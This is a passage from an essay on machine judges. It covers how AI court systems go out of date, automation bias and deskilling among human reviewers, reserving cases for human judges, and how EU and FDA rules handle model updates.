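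*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from simulated panels of 20 AI judges with a shared bias. With 100 to 400 human judgments, a statistical model could learn how the panel's answers related to people's and correct for the bias. This worked even when the AI judges were consistently opposed to the humans, because reliably wrong answers are still informative once the error is known. The correction worked less well when the AI judges were near-copies of one another and only partly out of line with people, which may well describe models trained on much the same old text. The human judgments also have to be recent, since a correction learned before attitudes changed would reproduce the old answers.

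AI auditors are most useful on their own when the change is already in writing. In the German and Thai tests, models often reached the right outcome when given the correct version of a statute, so an AI auditor with current legislation could find many decisions that rest on a repealed section. The legislature has supplied the outside evidence in those cases, but for a standard such as "reasonable" or "family", that evidence has to come from people who form their own view of the case. The court will need at least some people who can do that without first looking at the machine's answer.

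## Whether people able to check the machine will remain

Volokh's plan needs retired judges who can read a machine's opinions and tell whether they are right. He concedes that such people may run out, because if machines completely outcompete human judges and lawyers, there will eventually be no retired ones. He expects lawyers' written arguments to lose much of their purpose, since a machine that can read the evidence and the law may not need a brief. He also notes that people who rely on software to make decisions can get worse at making them, and that a whole legal system could lose its knowledge of the law in a similar way.

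He answers that some people will still know the law well enough to serve as evaluators, "whether as scholars or activists". Such people could be good at noticing social change. In the 1960s, a tenants' campaigner would probably have questioned Gammans sooner than a retired judge. But an auditor also has to read hundreds of ordinary files and decide which witness to believe or what a badly drafted lease means. Scholars mostly write about published opinions, in which a judge has already settled the facts, and activists often want one side to win. Most law students plan to practice law, and if they stop enrolling, many of the teaching jobs that support scholars will disappear.

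A shortage of evaluators would be easy to miss at first. Suppose a machine takes over a country's courts in 2030, when the youngest judges are 45. They could serve on Volokh's panel until they were 75, so the country would have experienced evaluators until 2060. By then, none of them would have decided a case in thirty years, and their standards for good judging might be as old as the first machine's. If it takes fifteen years of practice to produce a good judge, a government that noticed the problem in 2055 couldn't fix it before 2070.

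### A smaller legal community

The law professor Andrew Michaels thinks replacing human judges would remove much more than a supply of examiners. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers* (2020) opposes replacing life-tenured US federal judges with machines, partly because a machine may not adequately balance respect for precedent against the need to adapt the law. Perhaps more important, in his view, is that losing human judges would shrink the community of people who pay attention to the law. Lawyers, clerks, professors and legal journalists have strong reasons to follow what judges do, and he expects fewer people to bother without them.

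Michaels warned in a 2019 draft that this would leave the law "more susceptible to being co-opted". Suppose a government quietly has the supplier adjust a machine so that landlords win more often. Today, tenancy lawyers would notice within months that they were losing cases they used to win, and could explain to a journalist what had changed. Without those lawyers, each tenant would know only about their own lost case.

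The published article connects this to the courts' role as a check on the president and Congress. Michaels suggests that much of the courts' power to check them may come from the spread of legal knowledge through this community. Courts have no army, but a government that disobeys a ruling has more to fear if thousands of people understand the ruling and can say publicly that the government is breaking the law.

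Interest in a subject can survive after machines get better at it. People still play and study chess in huge numbers, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But they play chess for fun, and few will read tenancy judgments for that reason. Volokh expects machine judges to give written reasons for many decisions that human judges now announce in a line, which might help outsiders follow the law but wouldn't make them want to.

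No country has replaced its judges with machines, so nobody has been able to observe the effect Michaels predicts. The effect would depend on how much a country automates. If machines decide small debt claims and people keep the rest, most lawyers will still have human judges to study. The concern is much stronger if machines take over whole areas of law, such as housing or immigration, because the lawyers who specialize in them are the most likely to notice a change there.

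### Who decides in the courts of 2026

Courts that have adopted AI have so far kept a human in charge of decisions. Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in criminal cases. Its judicial department started the first phase of an AI platform in September. The platform's assistant analyzes certain kinds of case, recommends decisions and drafts judgments that cite statutes and earlier rulings, according to Al-Ittihad News Center's *Abu Dhabi Judiciary Begins Live Operation of the First Phase of Its Judicial AI Platform* (2026). The recommendations aren't binding, and a member of the judiciary makes the final decision.

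Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world's first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026) describes "full human supervision and validation", with a steering committee chaired by the department's undersecretary. The project's 18-month timetable is for introducing further phases, not for retesting the first one.

The assistant serves both prosecutors and criminal courts. If a prosecutor follows its recommendation and the judge then receives a similar one, the judge may take the agreement as confirmation, even though both recommendations came from the same software.

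Abu Dhabi has also planned to automate some simpler work. Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) describes systems that would process court and enforcement requests automatically and cancel restrictions once a debt is paid. A human check matters less here because whether someone has paid doesn't depend on changing public attitudes.

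England and Wales have given AI a smaller role. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, says that after "robust testing" AI will support judicial decisions but not replace them. Senior judges will work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on how to introduce it. The statement also covers oversight and review of the tools and explains how the judiciary will keep its approach under review. This is the clearest commitment to continued checking in any of these court projects. How much drift these reviews would catch depends on whether the reviewers look for outdated standards as well as security problems and invented citations.

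The government plans to test AI assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, to summarize documents, research precedents and identify cases ready for trial. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "highly controlled" tests before any wider use and said AI would play no part in judicial decisions. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, wanted clear guidance and said AI should help judges and qualified lawyers, not replace them.

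Even a summary can affect a decision. If it leaves out a fact because that fact rarely mattered in older cases, the judge may never learn of it. Ministers hope the tools will save thousands of hours of preparation. Judges probably spend some of those hours reading the file, which is how they would notice such an omission.

Two of California's largest courts are testing a tool that drafts orders and research reports, and the Los Angeles court began its pilot in February. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that judges have used it mainly in civil cases, but that documents mention a possible extension to criminal ones. According to their headline, readers won't know whether the tool is reviewing their case. A lawyer who doesn't know that software drafted an order has less reason to look for the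 mistakes software tends to make.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organization that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The program summarizes each side's case for the parties to check, then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews each draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. This review doesn't repeat the original test to see whether the program has become outdated.

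Volokh suggested arbitration as a testing ground partly because the parties can consent to it. He imagined a consumer group and a business group agreeing on a set of test cases and acceptable answers. They could repeat the exercise every year with new cases. Because their interests are opposed, the two groups would have different reasons to notice if the program had changed, or if it had not changed when it should have.

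### Whether a signature is a check

A second decision-maker with the legal power to reject the machine's draft is useful only if they have a fair chance of being right when the machine is wrong.

People find it hard to ignore a suggested answer, even an arbitrary one. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to roll a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a hypothetical shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave sentences averaging about eight months, compared with about five for those who rolled a low number. The participants knew their number came from dice. A machine's recommendation may be harder to ignore because it comes with reasons and citations.

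Experience only partly protects people from bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong, and the radiologists could ignore them. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

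Studies of real courts have found much less deference. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court provided a risk score in a randomly chosen half of almost 1,900 cases. The score had little overall effect on decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges in Virginia often departed from the sentencing advice that came with risk scores, particularly to be lenient to young defendants.

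So judges do not always approve what a machine proposes. But a risk score is one number, and the judge still has to do the rest of the work. A language model can draft the whole judgment, and a judge who rejects the draft has to write another. I therefore expect judges to defer more to drafts than to scores, although courts have not yet published a comparable experiment with draft judgments.

Some cases from 2025 show that judges can sign rulings without noticing obvious errors. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge in Georgia signed an order, prepared by one party's lawyer, that relied on two court decisions that did not exist. The appeal court, which suspected that AI had invented them, threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, also withdrew rulings that year after lawyers pointed out errors. They later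 told a US senator that an intern or clerk had used AI and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review.

These are a handful of mistakes among millions of rulings, so we can't use them to estimate how often judges overlook errors. But in each case someone on the losing side, part of Michaels's legal community, noticed the error, and the judge whose name was on the ruling did not. The errors were also the easiest kind to find, since anyone can look up whether a case exists.

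A court could measure how well its judges check drafts by occasionally inserting a deliberate mistake and stopping that draft before it reached the parties. Airport security services test their screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If judges caught only three of every ten planted mistakes, the court would know that their approval of other drafts meant little. But the people running the test can plant only mistakes they recognize. In 1970 they might have planted a reference to a repealed section of the Rent Acts, but probably not a draft that followed Gammans.

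### What the colonoscopy study found

A judge who decides without seeing the machine's answer avoids this kind of deference, but may still be out of practice. The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool marks suspicious areas on the video. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and afterwards used it in some examinations but not others. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

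| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though its true size is uncertain. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

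The study doesn't prove that using AI caused the drop, because the researchers observed what happened before and after and did not randomly choose which doctors would get used to AI. The clinics also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Trials usually find that this kind of AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, yet the last row of the table shows that detection with AI was lower than it had been without AI a few months earlier. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it may mean that something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had reduced detection in both groups.

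I would treat the study as a good reason to test whether judges lose skill, but not as an estimate of how much they would lose. Spotting a growth on a moving image is quite different from weighing arguments over several hours. The Polish doctors, though, were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI, while judges whose court had fully automated a type of case would get no practice at it.

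Courts would find it harder than doctors do to notice a loss of skill, in their case among human judges. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, but a court would have to compare its judges with other people, who may have lost skill too. If auditors became less accurate, audits would also have to be larger.

### Learning with the machine from the start

People who train alongside AI may never acquire the skill that experienced judges risk losing. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand Turkish high school students math practice with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with neither, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. The tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided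 this harm.

Legal research has mostly measured how well people work with AI tools. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students do six realistic tasks with and without AI tools, and found that the tools generally improved the speed and often the quality of their work. For choosing auditors, it matters more how well people can work without the tools after a few years of using them. The experiment did not test this, and there is little direct evidence on it in law.

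AI first takes over the work that has trained junior lawyers. In the Crown Court trials, officials compare the assistants to digital paralegals that summarize files and research precedents. A young lawyer may learn to recognize an evasive witness statement by reading three hundred of them, but it is unclear whether reading summaries would teach the same skill.

### Reserving cases for people

The most direct remedy is to have people decide a fixed share of cases without the machine's advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommended something similar for pilots in 2013, when it urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often because it worried that constant use of automation was weakening their skills.

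How many cases a court should reserve for human judges depends on whether it wants only to audit the machine or also to keep a certain number of judges working. Suppose the court handles 100,000 cases a year and a full-time judge can decide 500. Reserving 2% gives 2,000 cases, more than enough for the 1,250-case audit described earlier, but they would occupy only four full-time judges. To keep forty full-time judges, the court would have to reserve 20%. If it reserved only 2%, forty part-time judges could each decide one reserved case a week and spend the rest of their time on appeals, teaching or other legal work.

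Reserving cases for human judges would give some people a worse judge. If the humans were five points less accurate than the machine, the 2% reserve would cause 100 extra wrong decisions a year. But a five-point fall in the machine's accuracy would cause about 4,900 extra errors a year among the other 98,000 cases. If the reserved cases let the court correct such a fall one month sooner, they would prevent about 400 errors. The larger reserve is harder to justify this way because it would cause 1,000 extra errors a year. The case for it depends more on Michaels's argument that a country needs a legal community for reasons other than auditing.

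The court could reduce the harm by having the human judge record a decision before comparing it with the machine's. If the two decisions differed, another judge would hear the case. The first decision would still be independent, and the litigant would benefit from both. But a judge who knows about the backup might take less care.

The court should choose most of the reserved cases at random. If human judges only got the hardest ones, they would lose touch with ordinary cases, where an outdated rule can go unnoticed for years. They would also need to work from the original file, without the machine's summary or research. They probably can't be completely isolated from AI, because the lawyers on both sides may have used it to write their arguments, and the machine would have written more and more of the precedents.

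Training posts would help keep the reserve staffed. New judges could decide small claims themselves, give reasons, and only then see what the machine would have done. The Turkish experiment suggests that the order and type of help matter, although learning school mathematics is very different from learning to judge. A government would have to start paying for these posts well before it ran short of judges. It would also be tempted to cut them, because nothing would visibly go wrong for years. A statute that fixed the number of posts and the reserved share would make such a cut harder to hide.

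A standing panel of professional evaluators would be cheaper and could become expert at finding machine errors. But people who only evaluate may lose the skill of judging, so members should regularly decide reserved cases themselves. A panel also does little about the problem Michaels raised. If thirty people define what counts as a correct decision, a government could change the law by choosing or influencing those thirty, and few others would notice. The panel would be safer if several bodies appointed its members and it published its disagreements with the machine in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. That would still require outsiders who understood tenancy law well enough to follow the reports and cared enough to read them.

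## Whether a machine judge can be updated and still be trusted

If a court finds that its machine judge is out of date and leaves it alone, the errors will continue and probably grow. If the court changes the machine, nobody will have certified the new version, because the test results apply to the old one. A full new test after every change would solve this, but it would be so slow and expensive that the court would rarely update the machine.

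How much testing an update needs depends on what the engineers change. They can give the machine new documents, train it on new decisions, make its predictions account for the passage of time, or replace the underlying model.

### Giving the machine current law

Retrieval is the easiest way to update a machine judge. The model's parameters stay the same, and a clerk adds the new statute or judgment to the database. If the new document causes trouble, the clerk can remove it. As the German and Thai tests showed, this works well for changes that a legislature has written down, but it can't account for changes in attitudes that nobody has recorded.

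The search software may itself be a trained model, in which case it can go out of date too. Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, tested this on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They gave several search programs the facts of a case and counted how many of the earlier judgments cited in the ruling each program found. One program, BM25, is a keyword search that looks for words two documents share and gives rare words more weight. The others use a neural network that turns each document into a list of numbers and is trained to place a case close to the judgments it cites. The researchers trained these on cases up to 2014 and tested all the programs on cases from 2018–2022.

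Over the whole test period, the better of the two main trained programs placed 67.3% of the cited judgments among its first 1,000 results, out of about 14,100 candidates, compared with 60.4% for keyword search. But both trained programs declined more than keyword search in the later years. Santosh and colleagues explain that most of the judgments cited in 2018–2020 had appeared in training, while later rulings cited more that had not. The newer judgments were in the database, but the trained programs were worse at finding them.

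So adding a ruling to the database does not guarantee that the machine will use it. The models in this experiment were small by current standards and the test covered only five years, so a modern system might decline much less. As an easy precaution, a court could still run both kinds of search and check separately how well each finds the newest judgments.

Retrieval can also cause new errors. If someone adds a badly worded summary of a ruling, the machine may apply the ruling to cases it does not cover, in every courtroom from then on. The court therefore needs a record of who added or removed each document, and when.

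### Retraining on recent decisions

Retraining changes a model's parameters, so it can pick up changes that courts have made without announcing a rule, such as a gradual move towards shorter sentences for an offense. Retraining recovered most of the performance that Ovcharov's models had lost, but it required many recent human decisions.

Those decisions also have to reflect the change. County courts had to follow Gammans until the Court of Appeal ruled for Miss Fox in 1975, so retraining a machine in 1974 on their decisions would only have given it more examples of the old answer.

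After a reversal, old decisions outnumber new ones for years. Suppose the training data contain ten years of decisions from before the ruling for Miss Fox and one year from after it, with the same number of claims each year. Only one in eleven claims by unmarried partners would show the new answer. Engineers could delete the outdated decisions or give the recent ones more weight, but someone with legal knowledge would have to identify which decisions the ruling affected. Deleting everything from before 1975 would also remove much law that was still good.

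The side effects of training are harder to control than those of retrieval, because the same parameters affect many kinds of decisions. Training a machine to accept unmarried partners as family might also make it more likely to accept lodgers and friends.

### Building time into the model

Some researchers have tried to teach a model how the law changes over time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PILOT*, built a system that predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court will find a state has violated. They first measured the problem with an ordinary language model. It scored 0.796 when they mixed the years and 0.677 in a time-split test. (The score, micro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many predicted violations were correct with how many actual violations the model found.)

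PILOT takes account of time in two ways. It looks up five similar earlier cases and their outcomes, and it marks down older cases when choosing them. With the setting that worked best, the formula is roughly

adjusted similarity = similarity / (1 + gap / 6,000),

where the gap is the number of cases between the old case and the new one. A precedent 6,000 cases back has its similarity score halved, so a newer case will often take its place among the five.

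PILOT also includes a small neural network that receives only the date of the case. For each article of the convention, this network produces a correction that the system adds to its original prediction. A penalty during training discourages large corrections.

The data did contain a trend for the system to learn. By Cao and colleagues' counts, the court found a violation of the right to a fair trial in 61% of the training cases but only 36% of the later test cases. The share of cases with a violation of the ban on torture rose from 13% to 28%.

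PILOT scored 0.715 in the time-split test, compared with 0.675 for the ordinary model and 0.694 for the best rival method. When Cao and colleagues removed the part that handles time, the score fell by 0.015, much less than the 0.119 gap between the mixed and time-split tests. Some of that gap may exist because recent cases are harder to predict, which no date correction could fix.

The date correction is also crude. It is the same for every case decided on the same date, so in a machine judging tenancy claims it would raise a lodger's chance of counting as family along with an unmarried partner's. It can also only extend trends that appear in past outcomes. Before 1975, the outcomes of claims like Miss Fox's would have shown little trend, however much attitudes changed, because Gammans bound the county courts, so the model could not have predicted the Court of Appeal's ruling.

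Using such a correction in a machine judge has a more basic problem. If the court has recently found fewer trials unfair, that helps forecast the next result, but it isn't a reason to reject the next applicant's complaint. A time-aware model is better suited to monitoring, where a large correction for one kind of case could prompt an audit.

### Replacing the whole model

Companies that sell language models regularly replace them with new versions and eventually withdraw the old ones. A new version has usually learned from more recent text, so it may reflect newer statutes and current uses of words such as "family". But every parameter may have changed, and so may the answer to any question, including questions the old version answered correctly.

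An update can make a machine judge slightly more accurate while changing the results of many cases. Suppose a court replaces a machine that is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases with one that is right in 96%, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 cases, the new machine corrects 480 of the old one's 500 errors and makes 380 new ones. The court gains 100 correct decisions, but 860 cases get a different result. Real models tend to make some of the same errors, so fewer decisions would change, but the court could not tell from the two scores how many or which ones.

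The new errors may also fall on a particular group. In the Chinese tests, models often applied the new Civil Code to disputes that older statutes governed. A replacement that knew the Code better might judge current disputes more accurately but do worse on those that began years earlier.

Updating one system can also make another, unchanged system worse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that buys several AI tools from different suppliers. One tool scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to decide how easily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first supplier retrains its tool and makes it more accurate. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm tool, which its supplier tested with the old scores, may get worse. A court would face the same problem if one program summarized the file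 and another decided the case.

### What should trigger a new test

Volokh's test would take place every three years, whether or not anything had changed. A court should also test after any change to the model, its instructions, the search software or the settings. Settings are easy to overlook. In another of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses a supplier's settings page to change how a recruitment tool ranks applicants and the cutoff for the shortlist. Different people then get interviews, even though the code and the training data are the same.

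Events outside the machine, such as an important amendment, a higher court's ruling or a poor audit result, should trigger a test too.

Schnurr notes that under EU guidance on product safety, a manufacturer that modifies a product does not have to repeat tests of the parts the change doesn't affect. This rule is sensible for a washing machine, and probably for adding one statute to a database. It is much harder to apply to a retrained neural network, because nobody can be sure which of its decisions have stayed the same.

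The test should include old cases whose answers ought not to change, such as claims by widows. Examiners should compare the old and new versions' decisions case by case, since opposite errors would cancel out in an average. If an update changes none of 300 randomly chosen cases of this kind, the court can be 95% confident that it changes fewer than 1% of all such cases. In a court with 100,000 such cases a year, that could still mean several hundred changed decisions, so examiners need larger samples where mistakes are most harmful.

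The test set should also include cases whose answers ought to change, along with similar cases whose answers should stay the same. After the ruling for Miss Fox, a good set would have included long-standing unmarried partners, but also lodgers, friends, and couples who had lived together for only a few weeks. A machine that accepted all of them would have learned too broad a rule.

New kinds of case need a different test, because they have no established answer to score the machine against. A claim by a same-sex partner would have been such a case in 1975. Several people would have to decide the case independently before seeing the machine's answer. If they disagreed, the machine should pass the test by sending the case to a human judge.

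Sorting the cases into these groups requires legal judgment. In 1974 an examiner would probably have put claims like Miss Fox's among the cases whose answers should not change. An updated machine that decided in her favor would then have failed the test. So the people who choose the cases need to include some who doubt the current precedents, and the group should review the list of "unchanging" answers before each test.

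### The European and American rules

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts, as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that supplies the system, must assess it before selling it, then collect and analyze data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The Act's preamble states that AI should not replace judges' decision-making, so the rules are written for systems that propose decisions to human judges.

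These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". As Schnurr explains, this is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, exempts systems that continue to learn in use if the supplier decided on the changes in advance and assessed them.

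Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment. A supplier might write that it will "update the system to reflect current law and social attitudes" and argue that any later change was part of the plan. It is unclear whether that would be specific enough. Schnurr asks for clearer criteria and lists of examples. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

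Under Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a system for courts carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The supplier would normally also decide whether it had substantially modified the system and whether the modified system passed. Public authorities can investigate later, but they would have to know that something was wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reviews planned changes before a device goes on sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the system. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make to its AI, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

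The plan should state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each update could score one point lower than the last, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing. For a machine judge, the comparison with the original should cover only the answers that should have stayed the same, since the original may be wrong about the rest.

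If a new version fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the change. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance still requires manufacturers to check that other functions have not got worse, and it asks for criteria for returning to an earlier version of the device. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan may be selling its device illegally.

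In one FDA example that is especially relevant to courts, a manufacturer has permission to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer then has to use a different reference standard, the measure of a correct answer, so it can't follow the approved plan. The FDA would require a new application, even though the plan covered retraining.

A court could divide its updates in the same way. An approved plan would cover new statutes, new judgments and retraining to the existing standard. A decision that unmarried partners now count as family would change the standard, so it would need separate approval, even if the software changed very little.

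The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will run past patients' data through an updated model and tell patients about important differences. A court could easily rerun old cases in the same way, but acting on the results would be more awkward. Some people would learn that the new machine would have let them keep their homes. Courts generally treat decided cases as final, partly because other people have since relied on the result, such as a new tenant who may be living in the house. There is a stronger reason to reopen a decision if the old version misapplied the law at the time than if the law has since changed.

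The EU and FDA rules are better at controlling updates than at making sure they happen. A manufacturer with an approved plan may choose not to make the changes in it. In the EU, a machine judge that stays the same while society changes has not undergone a substantial modification, so only monitoring could reveal that it has become outdated. That monitoring would need recent reference judgments.

The EU's transitional rules may give suppliers a reason not to update a system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the new duties begin, suppliers can keep selling it without additional obligations as long as its design doesn't change. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 required systems for public authorities to comply by August 2030 in any case, so for most courts this incentive would be temporary.

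### Who decides that attitudes have changed

The three Court of Appeal judges who decided for Miss Fox heard arguments from both sides and gave public reasons, and the House of Lords or Parliament could have overruled them. If a supplier had made the same change in a software update, the landlord might never have heard about it. A supplier could also make such a change by accident when replacing the model.

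Whether the decision is judicial or political depends partly on the law concerned. Because the test for "family" was the ordinary man's view, deciding that this view had changed was part of applying the Act. But if a statute caps damages at a fixed sum, neither a judge nor an engineer has the authority to raise the cap, even if they think the public now favors higher awards.

The European Court of Human Rights is more willing than most courts to take changing attitudes into account. It calls the European Convention on Human Rights a "living instrument", which it interprets in the light of present-day conditions. Santosh and colleagues note that the convention's drafters deliberately used abstract language to leave room for interpretation. The court often considers how many member states have changed their own laws. A machine could count those states, but the judges still decide how many are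 enough and whether a right should depend on the count at all.

Even where courts have this authority, an update looks more like legislation than like a judgment. It immediately changes the result in every similar case, and no particular landlord or tenant is there to argue against it. A judgment settles one dispute and guides later judges, who can distinguish it from the cases before them.

The simplest way to keep the decision judicial is to require a human ruling first. If an audit or a group of complaints suggested that attitudes had changed, a court official could send a suitable case to human appeal judges, who would hear both sides and publish their reasons. Engineers would then update the machine to follow the ruling, and examiners would check that it had learned the ruling and nothing broader. The legislature could still change the law. This would be slower than Volokh's suggestion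 of letting a panel of evaluators choose a machine that reflects newer attitudes, but the losing side would know who had decided and why.

The court would also need control over the update. A government might pay for updates that help it as a landlord but not for those that help tenants. A supplier might refuse to alter a product that other courts use. Under the European rules Schnurr describes, anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. A court that corrected its own machine might therefore have to assess and document the system as if it had built it. Courts could avoid some of these problems by writing a duty to implement their rulings into the purchase contract, with a deadline and a separate budget.

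The appeal judges would have to be more precise than usual about dates. Lord Justice James could decide Miss Fox's case without saying exactly when attitudes had changed between 1955 and 1970. But a machine would also receive claims from people whose partners had died in 1958 or 1964, so it would need either a date from which to apply the new answer or an instruction to leave claims from those years to a human judge.
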